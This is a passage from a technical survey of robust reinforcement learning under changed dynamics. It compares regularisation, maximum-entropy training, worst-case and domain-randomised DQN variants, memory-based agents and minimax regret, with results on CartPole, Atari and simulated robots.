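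λ is also an imperfect measure of how well the agent is coping. It is low when the agent earns a lot even after bad transitions, but also when it earns almost nothing anywhere and so has little to lose. Doubling all the rewards doubles λ without changing the task, and so lowers the final radius unless α doubles too. Satheesh and colleagues report that results were stable when they varied α and the step size by a factor of ten.

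The experiments tested DR-SPCRL on four simulated bodies that run, walk or hop, using PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions. None of the agents was a DQN. After a million training steps, the agents faced disturbed observations, random actions or altered physical parameters. DR-SPCRL ranked first or second in 154 of 180 combinations and scored an average of 24.1% higher than the next-best method.

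The table shows average returns over five training runs for some of these tests. The first number in each cell is for physical parameters within 10% of their normal values, and the second is for those within 50%.

| Task and algorithm | Not robust | Fixed radius of 1 | Random radius | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,468; 386 | 1,517; 478 | 1,717; 448 | 2,339; 935 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 1,625; 611 | 477; 293 | 642; 368 | 2,015; 636 |
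| Walker2d, SAC | 4,130; 849 | 4,001; 805 | 4,766; 1,060 | 5,212; 1,662 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 675; 353 | 815; 415 | 1,217; 629 | 993; 555 |

Training with the full radius from the start badly hurt the PPO agent on Walker2d, which supports starting with a small one. An exception to DR-SPCRL's lead is Hopper with DDPG, where a radius drawn at random did better at every level of physical change.

Much of DR-SPCRL's advantage appears even when the parameters are nearly normal, so it may partly have helped agents learn the original task faster. With PPO on Walker2d, the DR-SPCRL agent kept 32% of its score when the changes grew from 10% to 50%, while the ordinary agent kept 38%. On HalfCheetah, also with PPO, the DR-SPCRL agent kept 40% and the ordinary agent 26%.

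It is also unclear what these agents were guarding against. As in CartPole, the simulated bodies move deterministically once an episode begins, so the KL set contains only the nominal model. If the algorithm uses only the one next state stored for each transition, the best λ is zero, and any penalty comes from a λ network whose output has not reached zero. Satheesh and colleagues attribute the better training scores to a regularising effect, which they think encourages exploration and keeps the policy from overfitting to the nominal dynamics.

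## Can regularisation make a DQN robust without a list of alternatives?

An agent can sometimes cope with dynamics absent from its training. In 2018, Mankowitz and colleagues trained a simple agent on CartPole with a 0.5-metre pole and no worst-case target. To their surprise, it balanced every pole they tested, up to 5 metres long. They searched over all the learning settings and got the same result.

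The agent's policy divided the space of states with a single straight boundary, applying a constant push to the left on one side and to the right on the other. Its value estimates did not depend on the cart's position or speed, and they grouped the pole's angle into eight ranges and its angular velocity into five.

A coarse rule of this kind can give the same action even when the next state changes. One push to the right on a still, upright pole makes it rotate to the left at 0.29 radians per second if the length setting is 0.5, and at 0.029 if it is 5. The correct response in both cases is a push to the left, and a boundary between "falling left" and "falling right" puts both states on the same side. A new pole length changes the agent's choice only if it moves the next state across that boundary.

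As in the RO-DQN test, all the new poles were longer and so fell more slowly. Mankowitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that deep networks needed RO-DQN's worst-case target to balance the longer poles. However, the deep network also learned a second task and used a different algorithm, so the comparison does not prove that its finer distinctions between states caused it to fail without that target.

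### L2 and dropout in Atari games

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, without fixing a coarse rule in advance. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested two common forms. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN's loss:

loss = (y − Q(s, a))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so that no prediction can depend on just a few of them. Farebrother and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 and dropped 5% of units in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer.

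They trained agents for 50 million frames on the default versions of four Atari games and then tested them in other modes of the same games. The table shows average scores over five training runs. The last two columns show the scores of a DQN trained for 50 million frames in the new mode itself and of an agent that always repeated the single best action.

| New mode | DQN | DQN with L2 and dropout | DQN trained in the new mode | Best single action |
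|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway: the same, with a harsher penalty for collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway: cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Hero: starts at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 2 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
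| Space Invaders: moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

Agents trained in the new mode did much better than the plain DQN in most cases, so difficulty alone does not explain its low scores. In Freeway, Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent every 500,000 frames. In the two modes with heavier traffic, its score rose and then fell as training in the default game continued, the usual sign of overfitting. With regularisation, the scores kept rising for most of the training.

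Regularisation raised the average in seven of the nine modes, but the gains are less impressive than that count suggests. In heavy Freeway traffic, the regularised agent scores only slightly higher than an agent that repeats one action. The researchers also chose λ and the dropout rates partly based on performance in other Freeway modes, so those modes were not an independent test. With hidden aliens, the standard deviation across runs was 258, almost as large as the average. Two of the modes hide objects from the player, so they mainly test changed observations rather than changed dynamics.

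Regularisation also lowered the agents' scores in the default games they had trained on, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway, from 9,034 to 6,506 in Hero, from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout and from 699 to 623 in Space Invaders. Some of this loss was due to slower learning, because after 100 million frames the regularised agent had recovered to 66.4 in Breakout, compared with 73.4 for the plain DQN. In Space Invaders, though, the gap had widened, with the regularised agent scoring 617 and the plain DQN 927.

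Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation is more useful as preparation for further training. After 50 million more frames of training in Hero's level-5 mode, the regularised network scored 4,105 and the plain one 497. Like DQN-URBE's recovery from a new pole length, this gain depends on further training, so it doesn't help a deployed agent with fixed weights.

### When a penalty equals a worst case

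L2 and dropout come with no statement of which dynamics they guard against. For some uncertainty sets, however, a penalty on the target gives exactly the worst-case value. The simplest is the L1 ball, in which the probabilities of the next states may change by at most ψ in total. This is the total variation set with d = ψ/2, so in the worst case that much probability moves from the best state to the worst:

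worst-case target = nominal target − γ × (ψ/2) × (highest V − lowest V)

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) prove this, along with similar formulas for other norms, in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*. For the earlier action that leads to states worth 100 and 0 and has a nominal value of 90, ψ = 0.2 gives a penalty of 10. This lowers the value to 80, the same result as the dual formula gives, but without a search.

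In their timing tests with up to 100 states, planning with the L1 penalty took at most 1.7 times as long as ordinary planning, while solving the worst-case problem by linear programming took more than 1,400 times as long. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses the same idea for learning from samples, listing ordinary value learning plus a correction term as one way to estimate robust values.

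The formula holds only if the best state has a probability of at least ψ/2 under the nominal model, so that there is enough probability to move. If the best state in the whole environment were worth 200 but this action could never lead to it, the formula would subtract 20 for a loss that cannot happen.

If the formula holds everywhere with the same ψ and the same highest and lowest values, every action in every state gets the same penalty. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change which policy is best, so the penalty can make the agent more careful only if it differs between states or actions.

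Kumar and colleagues show how to leave out next states that can't be reached from the current state, which makes the penalty depend on the state. One can go further and count only the states that each action can reach. If a second action leads to states worth 84 and 80 with equal probability, its nominal value is 82. The spread is 4, so the penalty is 0.4 and the worst-case value is 81.6, which beats the first action's 80. If both actions had the same penalty of 10, the first would still be ahead, by 80 to 72.

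These local spreads are hard to measure from a DQN's replay buffer. Each stored transition has only one next state, which has no spread, and using the spread over a batch of unrelated states gives every transition the same penalty. In CartPole without noise, the spread of possible next states is zero, so the local version reduces to a standard DQN.

A different uncertainty set leads to a penalty on the network's weights. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) measures changes in dynamics by an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference the change makes to the average of any function in a chosen class. Large weights allow the predicted values to change steeply with the state, so a small shift in the next state can lower the predicted value a lot. The paper therefore penalises all the network's weights except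 the last layer's bias, which shifts all values equally. This makes it more plausible that L2 regularisation helps against small physical changes, but the step from the theory to deep networks is a heuristic, and adding a penalty to the loss is not the same as computing a worst-case target.

### A regularised Double DQN

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) had already shown that many familiar penalties on the policy, such as a penalty for predictable actions, correspond to uncertainty about rewards alone. To cover uncertain transitions, the penalty must also depend on state values. The paper calls the result R², for "twice regularised".

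The R² penalty uses the overall size of the values rather than their spread. Kumar and colleagues object that the set of altered dynamics behind it is unrealistic, because the altered probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose 100 states are all worth 50. The spread is 0, and no change in the dynamics would matter. But the size of the values (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 500, so with a radius of 0.001 the R² penalty is about 0.5 per step.

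Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, kept the simpler set because the correction costs extra computation, and built a Double DQN with the target

y = r − α_r + γ × V(s') − γ × α_P × (size of the values in the batch)

Here α_r and α_P are the radii for rewards and transitions. The theory behind the target requires a very small α_P, below about 0.001 for γ = 0.99 and 100 states, and the limit shrinks as the number of states grows. A second condition amounts to requiring that α_P be no larger than the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. If any transition is impossible, as in most physical tasks, α_P must be zero, so the theorem allows no uncertainty about the dynamics.

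The experiments went beyond these conditions. Derman and colleagues trained a plain, a robust and an R² Double DQN on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, with five runs each and both radii set to 0.0001. An R² update took about three times as long as a plain one, and a robust update about 30 times as long. Under changed physical parameters, the R² agent did about as well as the robust agent, and both generally beat the plain one, though all three did about equally well when the pole's mass changed in CartPole. The R² and robust agents also did better than the plain one when the dynamics changed abruptly after 20 steps of an episode.

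These results are encouraging for a DQN that needs no alternative simulators, but the penalty probably did not work the way the theory suggests. The penalty was the same for every transition in a batch, and is about 0.056 for a batch of 32 states with a value of 100 each. Once it has settled, it does not change which action is best in any of the three tasks. In CartPole, it reduces the reward per step from 1 to about 0.94, so balancing for as long as possible is still best. In Acrobot and MountainCar, it lowers the reward for each step before the goal to slightly below −1, so finishing quickly is still best.

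The benefit must therefore have come from how the networks learned. For example, lower targets may have offset some of Double DQN's overestimation, though nobody tested this. In MountainCar, the R² agent was much more robust to changed gravity than the other two, and it had also learned the original task better.

### Rewarding random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to a coefficient α times the entropy of the agent's policy. Entropy measures how random the agent's choice of action is. In a version based on Q-values, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If the two pushes in CartPole have Q-values of 90 and 89.5 and α is 1, the agent chooses the better one 62% of the time.

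Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate the benefit with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. A standard agent always used the same route and almost always hit an obstacle that appeared only in testing. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, and some of them still worked.

They also prove that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on worst-case return over a certain set of dynamics. This goes beyond the result on rewards alone, but it is weaker than an equivalence and has several conditions. All rewards must be positive, and the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it should protect:

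training reward = (1/T) × log(r) + entropy of the next state

where T is the length of the episode. The second term requires knowledge of the dynamics unless their randomness is the same everywhere. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) ran into a similar difficulty with uncertain rewards. Some training reward always leads to the robust policy, but finding it means solving the robust problem first.

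The size of the guaranteed set is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger α gives more protection. One can think of this size as a limit on an opponent's total changes, which can be large in a few states or small in many. The theorem doesn't cover CartPole because a fallen pole earns a reward of 0, whose logarithm is undefined, and because CartPole's transitions are deterministic.

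Maximum-entropy training may still help somewhat in CartPole, because its values account for the agent's own later random pushes, which a standard DQN's greedy target ignores. A policy that lets the pole lean dangerously far is therefore worth less than one that keeps it upright.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments used continuous actions. In one, a robot inserted a peg into a hole that an opponent had moved. Standard and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither did beyond that. The two agents used different algorithms, so entropy may not account for the whole gap. A cleaner comparison, on the pushing task, varied only α and moved the puck mid-episode. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α withstood big shifts.

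### Protection against the wrong change

In Grand-Clément's three-state example, both actions can reach the same two states, so a spread penalty lowers their values equally. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, an agent trained with this penalty keeps taking action 1, and its return drops from 4.26 to 0.47, as a standard agent's does. A maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 takes action 1 67% of the time, and its return falls from 3.02 to 1.71. With α = 0.1, it takes action 1 more than 99.9% of the time and has almost no protection against the change.

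The order reverses for the two actions worth 90 and 82. The local spread penalty makes the agent choose the steadier action, while a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 takes the riskier one 99.97% of the time. Neither method needs a list of simulators, but choosing the penalty and its strength still requires some idea of what is likely to change.

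## Does preparing for the worst case help with dynamics nobody anticipated?

All the methods so far rely on a guess about what may change, expressed as a list of simulators, a radius or a penalty. Let F be the value that the robust Bellman equation gives to the starting state. With worst-case training, if the network has learned its values exactly, the agent earns at least F on average under every model in the uncertainty set. This lower bound is guaranteed at deployment only if the true environment lies within the set, a condition that Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) also state in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*.

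The guarantee extends slightly beyond the listed models. It also holds if the dynamics switch from one listed model to another at every step, or if each next state is drawn at random from those the models give, because an average of several values is never below the lowest of them. But F is a floor on average return, so the return in a single episode can be lower. If the network overestimates its values, the average return may also be lower than predicted, even when the dynamics are in the set.

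### How quickly the guarantee runs out

Now suppose the dynamics at deployment lie outside the set, at a total variation distance of at most d from the nearest model in it, for every state and action. The loss bound for a standard DQN applies here too, because it holds for any fixed policy. The guaranteed return falls to

F − γ × d × Rmax / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and F = 50, the looser bound reaches zero when d is about 0.005, and the tighter one when d is about 0.01. Returns can't be negative here, so a change of one percentage point makes even the tighter bound useless. With γ = 0.9 and F = 5, the looser bound reaches zero when d is about 0.056.

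In CartPole the guarantee ends even sooner. If the list contains poles of 0.5 and 1 metre, a pole of 0.75 metres is still outside the set. Its next states match neither model's, so d is 1.

A different bound uses how far the next state moves. Suppose the policy's value under the nearest model changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and the new dynamics shift each next state by at most h. One transition then costs at most L × h, and adding up the discounted losses gives

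loss ≤ γ × L × h / (1 − γ)

With L = 20, h = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 2 out of 100, so an agent could plausibly cope with a pole slightly longer than any on its list. This bound is not guaranteed for CartPole, because the value drops abruptly at the angle that ends the episode and no moderate L holds in every state.

### Floors, averages and adaptation

Coping with new dynamics can mean several things. Suppose three agents play in ten new environments, where the highest possible score is 200. Agent A scores 150 everywhere. Agent B scores 200 in nine environments and 20 in the tenth. Agent C scores 60 in its first episode in any environment and 195 in every later one.

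A has the best worst-case result, while B has a better average than A, at 182. C does worst if it gets only one episode per environment, but it averages about 194 over 100 episodes. Worst-case training is meant to produce a result like A's, and averaging is meant to produce one like B's. C needs a way to learn from experience after deployment.

How robust an agent appears depends on whether researchers measure its average or its worst-case return. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when agents' actions were disturbed, a non-robust agent had a good average return but an extreme drop in the worst case.

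### Two differences at once

In the early CartPole tests, RTD-DQN and RO-DQN differed from their standard baselines both in their targets and in the dynamics that entered their training. A table separates the two differences:

| | Standard target | Worst-case target |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal dynamics only | Standard DQN | Robust DQN with a distance-based set |
| Alternative dynamics as well | The missing control | RTD-DQN, RO-DQN |

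The tests compared the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, so they can't separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of the varied dynamics.

A fair control would use the same alternatives, and could even use the same replay buffer, but would pick one alternative at random instead of taking the minimum. In the earlier example, with next states worth 95, 90 and 60, RTD-DQN's target was 60.4. The control's target would average about 81.9. Both agents would need the same number of simulator steps, so any difference between them would come from taking the minimum.

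On average, the control's target equals that of a soft-robust DQN with equal weights. Derman and colleagues therefore came close to including this control in their 2018 CartPole test, where the soft-robust DQN also beat the standard one on longer poles. So at least part of the gain does not require worst-case training.

A control that uses domain randomisation has an additional advantage because the agent collects experience under the alternative dynamics. Zouitine and colleagues make a similar point about robust methods in their description of the RRLS test suite. They write that methods restricted to nominal samples have a better mathematical foundation but perform worse because they can't exploit transitions from the rest of the set.

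In the 2019 experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues, the robust agent beat domain randomisation with the same three models on a pole task and a pendulum task. In another of their experiments, the robust agent's lead over the ordinary agent depended on the choice of training dynamics. The nominal pole was normally the one least like the test poles. When the nominal pole was instead the middle or longest in the set, the ordinary agent did about as well as the robust agent. On the pendulum, even the middle setting was far from the test values, and the robust agent kept a large lead.

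### Worst cases against random sampling

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) ran a larger comparison with a fair control in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used three versions of each of six tasks, including CartPole. The default version had fixed physical parameters. The random version drew new parameters for each episode from a range around the default. In CartPole, for example, the pole length ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 and the push from 5 to 15. The extreme version drew parameters from just outside that range.

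They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, each with and without EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes. In the random version, the standard and EPOpt agents faced the same range of dynamics, so neither had the advantage of broader exposure. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes. The scores below are the percentages of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the six tasks and five runs. "Interpolation" means training and testing on the random version.

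| Agent | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2 | 8 | 2 |

EPOpt improved PPO's performance but severely worsened A2C's. Plain A2C, trained on whatever dynamics it sampled, had the best extrapolation score. Packer and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised methods.

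The failure with A2C is probably weak evidence about worst-case training itself. EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes before each round of updates, so 15,000 episodes allowed only 150 rounds. PPO takes many gradient steps per round, but A2C normally takes one, so the A2C agent may have had too few gradient steps to learn much. Its success rate was 2% even with fixed dynamics.

The gain with PPO is also hard to interpret. EPOpt raised the default score by 7 points, even though agents in that condition trained and tested on a single set of dynamics. Their worst episodes were bad only by chance, so selecting them could not have prepared the agents for other dynamics. Outside the training range, EPOpt kept 70% of its interpolation score and PPO kept 69%. EPOpt therefore seems to have improved PPO in general, without reducing the proportion of its score lost on unfamiliar dynamics.

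The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of success rates on three tests: training on default dynamics and testing on random ones, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. Only the last test measures how an agent performs outside a range of dynamics after training across that range. In the other two, EPOpt trained only on the default dynamics, so it had no alternatives to select from.

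The results on individual tasks are more informative for DQNs. PPO with EPOpt beat plain PPO on the pendulum and on two simulated bodies, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The gain was most striking on Hopper, where EPOpt nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score of 40%. EPOpt generalised worse than plain PPO on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, the three tasks with a short list of actions, which is the only kind of task a DQN can handle directly. Packer and colleagues infer that EPOpt needs continuous actions to work well. CartPole also left little room for improvement, since plain A2C succeeded in every interpolation episode and scored 94% on extrapolation.

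### Gains without any alternative dynamics

The top row of the earlier table allows another fair comparison, in which neither agent trains on alternatives. In 2021, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, tested whether worst-case training helps with changes that the training never simulates. They used soft actor-critic on five simulated bodies. Before each target calculation, an opponent nudged the observed next state in the direction that most reduced its predicted value:

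y = r + γ × Q(s' + δ, a')

The nudge δ had a maximum length of about 0.007 in normalised state units. The opponent was a simple linear function and never altered the physics. After training, the researchers multiplied the body's mass or its friction with the ground by various factors.

Agents trained against an opponent that chose harmful nudges earned high returns over a wider range of masses and frictions than ordinary agents did on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with ten runs each. The results were less satisfactory on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Stanton and colleagues also tried replacing the opponent with random noise, which they tuned separately. The opponent gave more consistent improvement across tasks than the noise did, so choosing harmful nudges worked better than just adding variety.

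This is the most direct evidence that worst-case training can help with unanticipated changes. However, the researchers compared limits on δ under the same changes of mass and friction as in the main test, so the limit they used may suit those changes in particular. They suggest choosing the largest limit that does not hurt performance in the original task, a rule that needs no knowledge of later changes. For HalfCheetah and Humanoid, this rule gives a policy much like the ordinary one.

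He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, made a similar comparison with table-based agents that could act only in the nominal environment. "Off-dynamics" means that the dynamics differ between training and deployment. In a small task with three steps and five states, the non-robust agent's reward fell sharply as the change in dynamics grew, and all the robust agents did better than it once the paper's measure of that change exceeded 0.6. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, the robust agents did better in most cases. Worst-case training thus helped without extra exposure, but mainly when the change was large.

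### How close the guess has to be

In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues tested agents on many dynamics outside the uncertainty set. In seven of their nine tasks, all three test values lay beyond the range of the training models. The walking robots, for example, trained with thighs of 0.225 to 0.25 metres and were tested with thighs of 0.35 to 0.4 metres. The robust agents still beat the ordinary ones in every task. The guarantee covers only dynamics inside the uncertainty set, so these results go well beyond it, though only the pole and pendulum tasks had a domain-randomisation control.

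The designers in these tests anticipated which parameter would change but misjudged by how much. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the effect of this error by changing the length used in one of the three training models. For the pendulum, they tested lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres and set the longest training length to 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0. The agent did better as this length approached the test values. For the pole, the test lengths were 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Performance was nearly optimal when the third training pole was close to these lengths. It dropped when that pole was 3.5 metres long, but the robust agent still did much better than the ordinary one.

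Worst-case training can be less effective when it prepares for the wrong type of change. Gu and colleagues compared three robust methods on tasks where a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object. In the door task, the distance to the door and the height of its handle varied together. One of the methods, ATLA, trains against an opponent that disturbs the agent's observations, which did not prepare it for this change. It was less robust than RSC, which generates additional training data with varied states.

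Training on the right changes does not solve the problem by itself either. Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, a method designed for shifting dynamics, on a four-legged robot under varying gravity and wind, and on a hopping robot with a varying torso and foot. OMPO trained with these variations throughout, yet it did significantly worse than in an unchanging environment. The experiment did not include a worst-case agent trained on the same variations, so it doesn't show which objective would have worked better.

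Zouitine and colleagues compared worst-case methods with domain randomisation in their tests of IWOCS, scoring each agent by its lowest result over a grid of parameter values. But the grid covered the same uncertainty set the agents had trained on, so the tests measured worst-case performance within that set and not performance under unanticipated dynamics.

### Rare states that become common

Even for dynamics inside the set, an agent may be unable to learn the policy that earns F. Suppose an agent reaches a certain state in one in a million training episodes, but would reach it in one in ten under the worst-case dynamics. If it takes 100 visits to learn the right action in that state, the agent needs about 100 million episodes. A standard agent loses almost no return by ignoring the state, but a robust agent can't ignore it because the worst-case dynamics lead there so often.

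He and colleagues measure this difficulty with a ratio, C. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the policy's worst-case dynamics by its probability under the nominal dynamics. C is the largest of these ratios, and it is 100,000 in the example. They prove that the total shortfall of any learning method over K episodes can grow in proportion to √(C × K). The average shortfall per episode can then be proportional to √(C/K), so an environment with a C a hundred times larger can take a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same average. They also construct environments where C is 2^(2A), where A is the number of actions, so C exceeds a million with ten actions.

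The problem disappears in tasks where the worst next state is always a dead end with no further reward, such as a fallen pole in CartPole. There, a total variation set only makes the dead end more likely and every other state rarer, and the agent has nothing to learn in the dead end.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that rare states cause no such trouble for KL and chi-square sets, and they prove bounds without assuming a limited C. But their bound for KL sets contains the factor exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps per episode. With five steps, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The bound for chi-square sets is much smaller, but it grows with the radius. A large C need not contradict this bound, because making a rare state likely also takes a large radius. For example, raising the probability of a next state from 0.1% to 50% takes a chi-square radius of about 250.

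### Agents with memory

A policy that depends only on the current state has to use one rule for all dynamics. An agent with memory can instead work out which dynamics it faces. In CartPole without noise, this is easy because the same push turns a short pole faster than a long one. A network that receives the previous state and action along with the current state has enough information to tell the two poles apart after one step.

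Yu and colleagues' method treats the unknown physical parameters as a hidden part of the state. If the agent could observe them, a single policy could be optimal for all parameter values. A worst-case policy, by contrast, guards against the worst values even when the actual ones are harmless. Since the agent can't observe the parameters, it has to infer them from its recent experience.

Their agent, a version of soft actor-critic, works as follows:

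1. A recurrent network reads the last ten steps of observations and actions and summarises them.
2. The rest of the network combines this summary with the current observation to choose an action.
3. During training, an opponent sometimes changes a physical parameter to a value between two thirds and one and a half times the normal one. It samples 20 values and mainly looks for the one that would change the next observation most.
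4. The opponent acts only when the agent seems sure of its action, and waits at least 40 steps between changes, so that the agent has time to notice the new dynamics.

The opponent looks for large changes, not harmful ones, so this is not worst-case training in the strict sense.

The agent with memory did best on Pendulum, CartPole and Hopper. It beat an agent trained with the same kind of opponent but without memory, so exposure to the opponent does not explain the difference. However, the memory also made the network larger. On Walker, the agent without memory did best, and the agent with memory got worse as the torso became heavier.

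Yu and colleagues also claim that their approach beats worst-case training, but this comparison is weak because their worst-case agent trained against disturbed observations, not altered physical parameters. In another experiment, they replaced the opponent with random parameter changes, and robustness still improved, but by less than with the opponent.

Packer and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested RL², whose recurrent network receives the previous action and reward along with the current state. The network kept its memory over two episodes with the same dynamics, and only the second counted, so it had a full episode to practise. With A2C, RL² still reached only 46% on interpolation and 34% on extrapolation, well below plain A2C. It did well only on the pendulum, where it scored nearly 100% on interpolation and 82% on extrapolation.

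RL² often failed to learn even the default task, so these scores mostly reflect how hard it was to train. Comparing A2C with and without memory avoids some of this problem. A2C with a recurrent network learned the default tasks well, scoring 81%, but scored 72% on interpolation, compared with 77% for A2C without memory. Memory evidently does not ensure that an agent learns to identify the dynamics.

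### When to find out and when to be careful

Such agents approximate an ideal called a Bayes-adaptive policy. Like a soft-robust policy, it maximises the average return over the possible dynamics, but its actions can depend on everything the agent has experienced. It can also select an action for the information it brings.

Suppose a delivery robot works for ten days. Each day it can do a safe job worth 0.4 or try a new route. The route has a 0.3 probability of being open for all ten days, which would make it worth 1 per day. Otherwise it is blocked for all ten days and worth nothing.

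- If the robot always does the safe job, it earns 4.
- If it always takes the route, it earns 3 on average.
- If it tries the route once and then does whatever is better, it earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.4 = 5.52 on average.

The Bayes-adaptive policy tries the route, and would do so even if the route had only a 7% chance of being open, because a failed attempt lowers the total by just 0.4. A max-min agent always does the safe job, because in the worst case the route is blocked and trying it would reduce the total to 3.6.

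Now suppose that a blocked route destroys the robot. Trying the route then has a 30% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 3. The robot can't use what it learns from finding the route blocked, so the safe job is better. Trying the route would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 40% chance of being open.

Identifying the dynamics is therefore better than caution when mistakes do little harm, the dynamics stay the same long enough, and the agent can use what it learns. CartPole meets these conditions, since the agent can infer the pole's length from any push and can usually undo a bad push with the next one. The 18-move crossing doesn't meet them, because an agent that survives ten moves has good reason to think the risk is low but has already taken more than half the risks.

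Agents that rely on memory also have trouble with unanticipated dynamics. A Bayes-adaptive agent that considers only pole lengths up to 5 metres cannot conclude that the pole is 7 metres long. If friction has changed instead of length, it may settle on a wrong length that explains the motion, or find that no length fits. A recurrent network has no explicit list of possibilities, but it has learned to interpret experience only from its training range. Either agent may respond confidently and wrongly. DQN-URBE recovered from a new pole length without having to recognise it, because its weights kept changing, but relearning this way takes many more episodes.

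### Minimising regret

Max-min training cannot distinguish between policies if the set of models includes one under which they all earn nothing. Stanton and colleagues noticed the same problem in testing, where all methods get the same worst-case score if the range of masses is so wide that each method fails somewhere in it. They therefore measured the area under the curve of returns, which is an average over the range.

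Minimax regret, the idea behind the worst-case design that Fujinami and colleagues tested, avoids this problem. It minimises the largest regret, which is a policy's shortfall against the best policy for each model:

min over π of ( max over P in U of ( best return under P − R(π, P) ) )

If a task is impossible under some model, even the best policy earns nothing there, so every policy has zero regret and the model doesn't affect the choice of policy. A nearly impossible model has little effect. In the 18-move crossing, adding the model with a 94% risk per move raises the largest regret of crossing only from 0.28 to 0.30, still well below the 0.61 for refusing.

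The delivery robot shows that minimising regret can also be reckless:

| Policy | Regret if the route is open | Regret if blocked and harmless | Regret if blocked and destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the safe job | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the route once, then adapt | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |

Trying the route is clearly right when a blocked route is harmless. When a blocked route destroys the robot, trying it still has the smaller maximum regret, 4 compared with 6 for the safe job. The agent would therefore risk the robot, even though this earns less on average than the safe job. If it could randomise, it would try the route 60% of the time, for a regret of 2.4 whether or not the route is blocked. Like max-min, the objective ignores probabilities, so it gives the missed opportunity as much weight as if an open route were likely. Adding a penalty of more than 2 for losing the robot would reverse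 the choice between the table's two policies.

Regret also takes more computation than a worst-case return. It requires the best return under each model, so a list of five pole lengths would mean training five specialists first. A score from a second, imperfectly trained agent could stand in for the best return, but if that agent fails at a difficult but possible task, the task looks impossible and drops out of the objective. The robust DQN's shortcut of choosing the worst model separately at every step doesn't work for regret, because regret compares whole policies under a single model. The maximum still covers only the models in the set, so someone must anticipate a change before the agent can minimise its regret under it.
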